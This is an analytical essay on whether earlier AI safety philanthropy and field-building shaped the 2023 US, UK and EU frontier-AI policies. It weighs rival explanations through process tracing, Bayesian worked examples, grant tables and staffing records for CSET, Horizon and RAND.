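# Did Earlier AI Safety Field-Building Decide the AI Policies of 2023? The Evidence from Documents, Staffing and Participants

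## The AI policies of 2023 and five explanations of them

In 2023 the US and UK governments and the institutions of the European Union wrote new policies for the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Several of these policies dealt with catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Ten years earlier, people discussed that idea mostly in a few small research institutes and on internet forums. In the meantime, a handful of donors had paid for research posts, training, fellowships and think tanks on the subject, a practice called field-building. People still dispute whether this spending caused the 2023 policies or merely preceded them, and some of the firmest claims on either side come from people with a stake in the answer.

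### The events

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public.
- 29 March 2023: The British government published a white paper on AI regulation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five general principles and put off any new AI statute.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the younger AI developer Anthropic, gave the White House voluntary commitments, including one to test models for biological and cyber dangers before release.
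- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies that trained a model above a compute threshold (an amount of training computation, here 10^26 operations) had to notify the federal government and hand over the results of safety tests.
- 1 November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park, near London, 28 countries, including the US, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. The signatories acknowledged short-term and longer-term risks, and accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
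- 8 December 2023: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political deal on the AI Act, with extra duties for makers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk".

These policies differ in how much they discuss catastrophe. The British white paper mentioned it only in passing, but seven months later the same government hosted a summit focused on it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and 2023 mainly added the duties for general-purpose models. American policy addressed catastrophe alongside many other concerns. When Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November, its tasks included guidelines for evaluating dangerous models, as well as guidance on labelling AI-generated material and on algorithmic discrimination. A cause that explains the passages on catastrophe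 therefore explains only part of what governments wrote that year.

The policies were also weaker than the press conferences suggested. Perrigo (2023), reporting from Bletchley for TIME in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that the delegates did not attempt to agree on enforceable rules. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's main announcement was that companies would give governments early access to their models for testing. He had announced much the same thing in June and did not explain what had changed.

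### Field-building before 2023

Field-building means funding research posts, training, fellowships and organisations so that a subject has experts and ideas ready. Unlike ordinary lobbying, it seldom aims to win votes on a particular bill. The distinction is less clear once those experts start advising governments, and much of the disagreement about the 2023 policies concerns such cases.

The field's history predates its large donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, begin it in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's original purpose was to hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to think such a system might wipe out humanity, and they turned to preventing that. Nick Bostrom founded the Future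 of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2003, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two institutes' ideas to many more readers. A small group of private donors paid for the early work. Campos and Schiff note that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research. During the 2010s this circle overlapped more and more with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and part of which prioritizes catastrophic AI risk.

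*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists other kinds of organisation that followed, including an open letter for safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures, a January 2017 conference at Asilomar in California that produced a set of principles, and new research centres such as the Centre for Human-Compatible AI (2016) and the AI Now Institute (2017). Their outlooks differed. AI Now works on the present social effects of AI, and its director was later among the fiercest critics of the Bletchley summit.

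The largest funder of work on catastrophic risk was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna finance it. It began giving in this area in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that in 2016 its staff thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI, meaning a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within twenty years. They saw few obvious things to do about it, so they funded academic research, new institutions and training. By its own account in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the organisation and its partner fund Good Ventures still provide "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. The people and organisations that such donors supported before 2023 can be called the safety network.

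The donors' aims were on record before 2023. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post by Muehlhauser, who was in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, describes four kinds of grant. The first paid for research on how AI might develop and which policies would help, for instance at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The second supported research and advocacy for aims the staff already favoured, such as better methods of checking that an advanced system is safe. The third funded scholarships and career advice to find and support talented newcomers. The fourth paid for training and advice for officials from bodies such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

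Muehlhauser opened with a precedent for how philanthropy was meant to influence policy, by funding experts and introducing them to policymakers when a crisis created demand for their expertise. As the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on loose nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote its report, the head of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and the senators then introduced a bill that Carter had helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser claimed only that the story shows that governing a technology can sometimes matter a great deal.

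In the same post, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals in 2020. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower catastrophic risk or raise it by giving the lead to countries with looser standards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the donor wrote the 2023 agenda in advance and then had it carried out. It fits quite well with a looser version, in which the donor chose people who shared a concern and those people later chose the policies.

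The safety network briefly had a second big donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX backed a Future Fund that gave to many of the same causes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) partly credits this money for AI safety ideas reaching the mainstream that year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT appeared. The network therefore entered 2023, the busiest year in its history, just after losing a funder from which its supporters had expected tens of billions of dollars.

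A separate field, usually called AI ethics, had spent the same decade working on bias, discrimination, transparency and the power of large firms. Campos and Schiff judge that field unusually successful in policy, because most government documents on AI strategy had long sections on ethics by the early 2020s. Any account of what the safety network achieved in 2023 has to allow for the other experts and texts that governments could already draw on.

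### Five explanations

Stated baldly, the rival accounts of why governments did what they did are these.

1. Preparation supplied the ideas and the people.
2. Philanthropic money manufactured the agenda.
3. Experience of chatbots moved the public and politicians.
4. AI companies steered governments towards distant risks.
5. Preparation made little difference.

The plainest statement of the preparation account comes from the funder. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024), writing as Open Philanthropy's chief executive, argued that its grantees were ready when the debate arrived because they had worked on AI risk for years. Without that effort, he thought, fewer people with AI experience could have helped and "policymakers would have been slower to act". He said grantees contributed to events including the British summit and the US executive order, but acknowledged that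 the organisation's part in the year's developments was sometimes modest. Berger had reason to overstate that part to show results, and to understate it because the press had spent several months portraying the organisation as a sinister influence. His claim about what would have happened without the grantees' work is an opinion, and he does not test it in the post.

This reasoning predates the events of 2023, however, and did not come only from people with their own results to promote. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argued from history that the structure of an expert community affects how much it can shape policy. Its cautionary example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a lasting caricature of the field. It found a more encouraging example in the technical and social scientists who came together in the 1950s and 1960s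 to oppose anti-ballistic missile systems. It concluded that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its distant ones should cooperate, but neither group showed much enthusiasm for doing so in 2023.

The accusation that money had created the agenda reached a wide public on 13 October 2023, about two weeks before the executive order, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called it a familiar playbook of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".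 Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the focus on extinction to yield policies "fundamentally inappropriate" to the harms AI was already doing. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Lazzaro was summarising Politico's reporting, so the newsletter is not a second source for it. The word "covertly" also needs care, because Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website, although it was harder to see who backed Horizon.

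The political scientist Daniel Drezner suggests that a modest sum can have an outsized influence on debate and policy when it is spent on dangers that seem decades away, because few interest groups form around them. This argument would apply whether the donor's cause was sound or foolish.

Drezner's point applies more broadly than he suggests. The preparation account and the manufactured-agenda account make nearly the same causal claim, that early money put people in position and governments that lacked expertise relied on them. Politico found that supporters and critics of the network agreed that it grew out of Washington's shortage of staff who understood the technology. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said offices needed such people partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists.

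The two camps disagree on two judgements that staffing records cannot settle, one of which concerns legitimacy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk. Even here, the proposed remedies assume that the influence exists. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), for instance, responds to the "outsized policy sway" of a small group by proposing that its members document and disclose more of their work, so that outsiders can check it.

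The other judgement is whether the worry about existential risk from AI is sensible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims, many of them unsubstantiated, and little attention to institutions or corporate power. A reader who accepts that verdict will see a planted agenda where Berger sees timely expertise. Their verdict is about the quality of the academic literature, though, and a government could have had good reasons that are badly stated there.

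The critics' account and the preparation account still differ in one causal claim. Saying that money *manufactured* an agenda implies that it crowded out another agenda that would otherwise have prevailed. Venkatasubramanian made this point when he said that Congress gets "one shot" at technology before it stops paying attention. The preparation account does not imply any crowding out. Evidence that work on discrimination or copyright lost its place in a draft or its slot in a legislative calendar would therefore favour the critics' account over the preparation account, while evidence that a fellow drafted a paragraph favours both.

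The chatbot explanation is the one most newspaper readers would have given at the time. Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT's popularity "breathed life into a formerly-niche school of thought" about existential risk and prompted policymakers to consider regulation. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, also dates the surge of attention to November 2022, and it describes the European Commission as moving swiftly to legislate in response to the debates on AI risk. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so that description can fit only the Act's later provisions on general-purpose models. The study also draws on research on how national media set the political agenda, which helps explain how millions of people trying a chatbot could lead ministers to feel they had to act.

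Fear alone did not lead every politician to a specific law. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that a year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and wanted to know precisely which harm a law was supposed to stop. Turning alarm into law requires someone to define the threat and the rule, and the chatbot account does not explain who did so.

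Those who blame the companies argue that regulation can benefit them. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, told TIME at Bletchley that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She said that when industry sets the tone, governments do regulate, but the regulation entrenches industry. Raji similarly told Politico that she thought licensing the makers of advanced models would leave only a few rich firms able to comply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also lists OpenAI's own grants for research on controlling superhuman systems alongside the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

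The companies disagreed about regulation, which complicates the company account. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". The 2024 lobbying campaign that Politico described, led by IBM and Meta, pushed in the opposite direction from the one Kak feared. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would burden the firms with the most resources, since smaller developers build nothing dangerous enough to be covered. Many experts whom Politico consulted rejected this. The company account also overlaps with the manufactured-agenda account at several points, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant. Anyone who accepts both accounts has to explain whether the companies or the funders were directing the agenda.

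The claim that preparation made little difference is harder to attribute to anyone in particular. It serves mainly as a baseline for testing the other explanations, and the closest thing to a public defence of it is a set of denials from the institutions involved. A spokesman for Senator Richard Blumenthal said he "makes his own, independent decisions on policy". Senator Todd Young's office said that its Horizon fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. RAND, a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy grants, said no funder could influence its findings. One would expect these statements whether or not they were true, so they carry little weight. A serious version of the claim would rest on substitutes for the preparation. The scientists who signed the 2023 warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had reputations that did not depend on donors, and governments with access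 to such people might have produced similar texts without any fellowships. The chatbot account, taken to its conclusion, also implies that preparation made little difference.

### Decisive for attention, for content or for speed

The disagreement is partly about what "decisive" means. Field-building was decisive if events would have gone differently had the donors given nothing to AI work before 2023 and all else stayed the same. The difference could be in whether governments acted on AI at all in 2023 (attention), what their texts said (content), or how soon the texts were ready (speed).

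The funder largely concedes that ChatGPT, rather than its own grants, drew attention to AI. Berger wrote that he and his colleagues were surprised by how much interest ChatGPT aroused. But governments can attend to AI without attending to extinction. In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in the training of large models, and the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues point out that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's wording to the European Parliament that September. ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government, but the wording she used came from an organisation in the safety network. It is hard to know whether she would have found similar wording elsewhere.

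ChatGPT is least useful for explaining the content of the policies. Using it does not suggest to anyone that a reporting duty should begin at 10^26 operations, or that a government should found an institute to test models for help with biological weapons. Such measures come from people who have already thought about them, and these people might work in the safety network, companies, universities or security agencies. The content also remained open to change until late. Kak said that early signals pointed to a summit almost entirely about far-off harms, and that its scope widened near the end to include nearer ones, which she welcomed. Her side of the argument therefore had some effect, which counts against a theory of complete capture.

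The executive order came eleven months to the day after ChatGPT. Berger's claim that officials would otherwise have been slower concerns this interval, and it is narrower than the claim his admirers and critics tend to attribute to him. Fast work does not prove that anyone had prepared, because political pressure also makes governments hurry. But hurry makes existing texts more useful, because a civil servant with three months to produce a text will borrow more than one with three years. If that is right, the shock of ChatGPT and the decade of grants worked together, and it may make little sense to ask which mattered more.

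Some of the disagreement goes away when the three outcomes are considered separately. Someone who says that chatbots put AI on the agenda and someone who says that prepared experts got the texts written sooner can both be right. The explanations still conflict over content, because the same few clauses might have come from the safety network or the companies, or other people might have written them without the network.

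## How process tracing tests such explanations

Nobody can rerun 2023 without the donors' grants, but an investigator can work out what evidence each step of an explanation should have left in drafts, diaries, budgets and memories, and then look for it. Political scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence from within a single case. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2016) uses the method to judge whether a programme contributed to an outcome, which is the kind of claim Berger made for Open Philanthropy's grantees.

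The methodologists Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen prefer to describe a causal mechanism as a chain in which each link is someone doing something. For the preparation account, the chain would run roughly as follows. A donor pays for a research post. The researcher works out a proposal and gets it to an official, by briefing the office or by joining it. The official puts the proposal in a draft, and the draft gets through the other departments that have to approve it. Grant databases document the start of this chain well, and the published policy documents its end. The steps in between happened mostly in private, and an argument that goes straight from the grant to the published text omits them.

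### The four tests

Stephen Van Evera set out four tests in 1997. Collier sorts them by whether failing a test rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting an explanation. One example is Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. A donor who shaped policy would probably have paid for such posts, but so would a donor who tried to shape policy and failed.

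An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing does not prove it. The claim that ChatGPT prompted the EU to legislate on AI fails such a test, because the AI Act was proposed before ChatGPT was released. The narrower claim that ChatGPT prompted the Act's duties for general-purpose models passes, but this supports it only weakly, because much else happened in 2023.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament. This is smoking-gun evidence that a text from the safety network had reached the Commission's president, because two people would not independently write the same sentence about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If she had used other words, the network might still have influenced her. The match does not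 show that the sentence changed anything in the law.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A hypothetical example is a file on the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold containing an early draft with no figure, a dated memo in which one adviser proposed 10^26 operations, and a drafter's note that adopted the figure and recorded that nobody else had suggested one. Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare, but Collier notes that several weaker ones can together support the same conclusion. He illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which hoop tests clear two suspects in the death of a racehorse's trainer and a few minor clues then implicate the horse. Elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete and only one of them is correct, and neither assumption is safe for 2023.

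A clue's category depends on what the investigator already knows. In the same story, an unusual surgical knife found with the dead man is a smoking gun if the investigator thinks it could have had only one purpose, and a straw in the wind if he thinks it merely odd. Likewise, the appearance of the figure 10^26 in the order is strong evidence of a group of advisers' influence if they alone had been proposing it. But any competent engineer might have picked that figure if it was just the next round number above the computation used to train the largest models of the day.

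Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that details like this matter because different causes can produce the same general kind of outcome, but the outcomes usually differ in their features. If the recession of 2008 caused the rise of populist parties in Europe, for example, those parties should have done best in the regions it hit hardest. Another such feature is speed. Wang cites Anna Grzymala-Busse's argument that when institutions are built quickly, a small elite probably built them, because mass consultation takes time. By that reasoning, an executive order that came eleven months after ChatGPT was probably the work of a fairly small circle. But the preparation account and the company account both involve a small circle, so speed does not help distinguish them.

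### What each explanation implies

The most useful predictions are those that rival explanations do not share. The bottom row of the table shows how well each kind of evidence can distinguish the five explanations.

| Explanation | Funding and staffing | Drafts | Timing | Testimony | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Grants for the specific measures before ChatGPT; grantees near the drafters | Clauses match the network's earlier papers | Proposals exist before November 2022; texts follow fast | Drafters name the papers or advisers they used | Detailed texts mainly where the network had people |
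| Manufactured agenda | The same | The same, and clauses on discrimination or copyright shrink | Officials turn to catastrophe after fellows arrive | People with rival proposals describe losing their place | The same, with rival work displaced there |
| Chatbots | No pattern | Clauses address faults that users could see | Interest jumps after November 2022 everywhere | Ministers describe trying a chatbot | Similar reactions wherever people used chatbots |
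| Companies | Firms' money and meetings cluster around the decisions | Clauses match company submissions and spare company interests | The turn follows meetings with executives | Officials cite executives' warnings | Strongest where the firms lobby hardest |
| Little difference | People without grants hold the same posts and do the same work | Clauses match ideas in wide circulation | Offices with and without the network's staff move at the same pace | Drafters name sources outside the network | Similar texts where the network was absent |
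| **Tells them apart?** | **Barely:** the first two agree, and a grant can be wasted | **Yes, on content,** if the drafts carry dates | **Yes, on attention;** weakly on content | **Weakly,** because of motives | **Yes:** best check on "little difference" |

Several rows could be true together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare", although most guidance on process tracing assumes them. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reply that one can always turn overlapping causes into separate hypotheses. Their example concerns presidents who break a promise to protect domestic industry, either because they think economic openness serves voters better, because they hope to profit from it, or both. They split these motives into five hypotheses, ranging from mostly serving voters, through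 an equal mixture, to mostly seeking profit. They admit that it is hard to say exactly what "mostly" means.

For 2023, separating attention, content and speed helps make mixed hypotheses specific enough to have rivals. One such hypothesis is that ChatGPT led to the order being commissioned and prepared experts supplied the reporting duty. A rival could accept the first half but credit the companies with the duty.

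### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the logic behind all four tests. One starts with odds between two explanations and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a think tank advised a government, and the final text closely matches the advice. Under explanation A, the drafters took the clause from the think tank. Under explanation B, they worked it out from ideas in general circulation and would have written much the same clause anyway. As an illustration, suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and a close match has a 60 per cent chance under A, since drafters rewrite much of what they borrow, and a 15 per cent chance under B. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15 =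 4, so the match moves the odds on borrowing from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

That calculation applies if the think tank wrote its advice before drafting began. If it wrote the advice afterwards, a match is much less surprising under B, because officials who consult outsiders in the middle of a draft tend to reveal what they have in mind, and an adviser who wants to be heard may recommend what is already likely. The probability of a match is then perhaps 50 per cent under B and still 60 per cent under A. The ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability of borrowing to about 55 per cent, so an equally close match is now only very weak evidence of borrowing.

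The date of the advice is also evidence, because advice that shapes a text usually arrives early. Suppose late advice has a 30 per cent chance under A and a 60 per cent chance under B. If the advice came late, the odds of 1.2 to 1 halve to 0.6 to 1, and the probability of borrowing drops to 37.5 per cent, below where it started. With the same figures, an early date would have raised the odds to 7 to 1 from the original 4 to 1. The same calculation applies to real cases, including RAND's advice on the executive order, and the first step is to establish when each document was written.

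Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an explanation with named rivals, because "not A" covers too many possibilities for anyone to judge how probable the evidence would be. In the example of the early advice, leaving aside the evidence of its date, a third explanation, C, might be that a company proposed the same clause and the drafters took it from the company. A match with the think tank's advice is then about as likely under C as under A, say 60 per cent. If the three explanations start out equally likely, A and C each end at 44 per cent and B at 11. The match makes B much less likely, but it does not help decide whether the clause came from the think tank or the company.

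They also suggest measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, the scale used for sound, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, which is a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. Five matching clauses at 4 to 1 each would reach that level, since 4 to the fifth power is 1,024, but only if the matches were independent, which they probably would not be. If the drafters and the think tank had both read the same earlier paper, one match would make the other four unsurprising.

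Fairfield and Charman regard the four named tests as unnecessary because evidence differs by degree, not type. They also warn that any numbers put on this sort of evidence are partly arbitrary. Bennett (2022), reviewing their later book in *A Seminal Achievement*, thinks their work clarifies the reasoning even for people who prefer to leave the numbers out. That seems right for this dispute, since a critic and a defender of Open Philanthropy who disagree about the 15 per cent now know to look up how many other people were proposing the same clause at the time.

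### Expert communities and a forecast from 2020

The preparation account includes a general claim about when governments listen to experts, and political scientists had a theory about this long before 2023. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening article of a special issue, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. In this theory, officials who face a complex problem do not know what their own interests are, so they turn to specialists to interpret the problem. If the specialists then gain posts inside the bureaucracy, their influence can become permanent.

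*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) describes how a group of specialists persuaded governments to include services in the general trade agreement. Governments had not discussed services as a matter of trade when the talks started, and once they accepted the idea, the group's influence waned. The theory of epistemic communities also has limits. Haas concluded from John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the post-war settlement that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the "political whirl".

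Cross separates epistemic communities from lobbies, which have a fixed agenda, and from advocacy networks, which rest on shared ideals. An epistemic community has to derive its policy goals from its expertise, or it loses authority with the officials it advises. Politico's critics in effect denied that the safety network met this condition. The network is hard to classify because many of its members had technical or policy training and many also shared a moral outlook. Haas's definition allows for both.

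In 2020 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied the theory to AI in *Activism by the AI Community*. He took from Cross five conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient. Belfield thought AI was both, and expected it to stay that way.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them. He saw no sign that officials were losing interest.
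3. The field has respected quantitative data and deals with technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions. He thought this held for biased algorithms, where researchers could count errors, and less well for autonomous weapons, where there were no casualty figures yet.
4. The experts act early, or while the process is still technocratic. They had done so, but he expected the terms of debate to harden.
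5. The experts are credible, and more cohesive and certain than their competitors. He left open whether that would last.

Less than three years before ChatGPT's release, Belfield concluded that the window for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close. One reason was that technical breakthroughs, "such as language models and fake news generation", could keep posing new policy problems.

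He wrote before the events, so he could not have chosen the conditions to fit them, but this is only a partial safeguard. His AI community included academics, engineers, campaigners and Google employees who walked out over sexual harassment, so influence for either the AI ethics field or the safety network in 2023 would have supported his account. He also worked at a centre devoted to existential risk, and choosing his paper today from everything written about AI politics in 2020 reintroduces some hindsight.

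The conditions yield expectations that could turn out wrong. ChatGPT made AI salient, and the fellows gave the safety network access. The network was weak on quantitative data, since nobody can produce statistics on a catastrophe that has not happened. Its cohesion was also doubtful, because people worried about present harms quarreled with people worried about distant ones. Cross reports Anthony Zito's finding, from EU policy on acid rain, that expert communities in the EU have more influence early in policy-making. The network should therefore have influenced the executive order, which the White House started from scratch, more than the AI Act, which was already two years into negotiation. If the drafting records showed the opposite, they would count against the preparation account, at least in the form this theory gives it.

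### Standing difficulties

Officials' papers from 2023 remain mostly closed, which limits what a failed search can prove. If every borrowed clause left a memo behind, and one such memo in twenty had become public, an investigator who found no memo should cut the odds of borrowing by only a twentieth. The public record is also biased, because think tanks publish their advice to reach readers, while companies and security agencies give much of theirs in private. Searching public documents will therefore tend to exaggerate think tanks' influence.

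Participants have reasons to claim credit or to deny it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, and asking how likely that person was to make it under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser says that a pension reform passed because the president made a persuasive public appeal, and the rival explanation is bribery. The adviser might well say this in either case. The same is true of Berger's statement that his grantees contributed to the executive order. His admission that the interest in ChatGPT surprised him is stronger evidence, because a funder eager to look far-sighted would not volunteer it.

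Finally, several causes may each have been necessary, as the shock of ChatGPT and the prepared experts perhaps were for the executive order. Replaceable causes are harder to assess. Suppose a think tank supplied a clause that a university or a company would otherwise have supplied a month later. Process tracing would correctly trace the clause to the think tank, but field-building would not have been decisive for its content, though it might have been for its speed.

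The philosopher Rosa Runhardt has raised a general version of this objection. She points out that a study of the Second Chechen War showed that foreign fighters arrived, training camps followed, and radical tactics came after the camps, but offered no evidence about what would have happened without the camps. The same kind of evidence is missing for the fellows who arrived in Washington between the grants and the executive order. Runhardt proposes finding similar cases that lacked the supposed cause. Wang answers that complex political events seldom have similar enough cases, and that the detailed features of an outcome can supply some of the evidence. For 2023, the nearest candidates are governments that faced the same chatbots with fewer prepared experts to call on, but they differ from Washington and London in many other ways.

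## Grants and staff placements before and during 2023

The preparation account starts with grants from Open Philanthropy and its partner fund, Good Ventures, that paid for staff posts. From 2019 to 2023 they committed about $133 million to three American organisations that advised the government on AI or supplied it with staff. They published the sums, dates and reasons for most of the relevant grants.

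| Award | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launching the think tank |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| 2022 | Horizon | About $2.9 million | The first class of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
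| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | General support |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, a graduate school, China studies and research |

Several of these awards covered later years, so the recipients had not spent all the money when President Biden signed the executive order. The last award came in the same month as the order, too late to have paid for much of the work behind it.

### A think tank with one main donor

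Open Philanthropy explained its 2019 grant on the page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its staff thought national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. They expected governments to face more frequent demands for action on AI, and they wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. Berger claimed in 2024 that grantees were ready when the debate arrived, which matches an aim Open Philanthropy had published five years earlier.

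On the same page, the staff listed the risk that CSET might draw attention to AI as a security matter and so bring on regulation too early, which they thought could do harm. They also relied heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, and wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021. Five months later, when Dewey Murdick was director, the funder awarded CSET another $38.92 million.

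Published totals for CSET's funding differ slightly. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, which equals the original $55 million plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. The funders' records add up to $101.92 million, which includes the original $55 million, $8 million that Open Philanthropy lists for January 2021, and $38.92 million listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET gave a figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Whichever total is used, nearly all of CSET's money came from one donor.

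Most of the founding team that Open Philanthropy named in 2019 came from national security. It included a former CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a former Pentagon planner for cyber policy and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. It said that former employees were working at the National Security Council, in Congress and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It also called the new funding a vote of confidence in its work and in "its policy outcomes". A critic could fairly cite that phrase as evidence that the donor was rewarding influence on policy, though a think tank announcing a large grant would be inclined to stress its influence.

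### Matheny, Buchanan and the law on borrowed staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to borrow experts from universities, think tanks and similar bodies for jobs that are hard to fill. The expert usually stays on the home institution's payroll, and the government may reimburse that institution or an outside body may cover the cost. Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner described the Act as the legal basis for the placements they criticised.

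In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, before he founded CSET, and he held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. In that period he used the 1970 Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and assigned him to help form the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

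Because of the reimbursement, the public paid Buchanan's White House wages, which weakens the simplest version of the charge, that a billionaire paid them. Open Philanthropy's money had mattered earlier, when it created the project Buchanan ran and the institution where Matheny could see his work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. He also said that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts.

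These documents concern hiring in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released and more than a year before the executive order. They show who recruited whom and who paid, but contain no evidence about who drafted any 2023 policy. Officials commonly hire people they have worked with, so Matheny would probably have recruited from his old think tank whether or not its donor had any influence on policy. The newspaper also acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

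Its main example of Buchanan's influence is the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which the news site Semafor credited him with helping to design. The first came out in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain them. They are good evidence that someone from a funded think tank could help make important AI policy without a public shock. But rivalry with China gave the administration a reason to restrict chips that was unrelated to human extinction.

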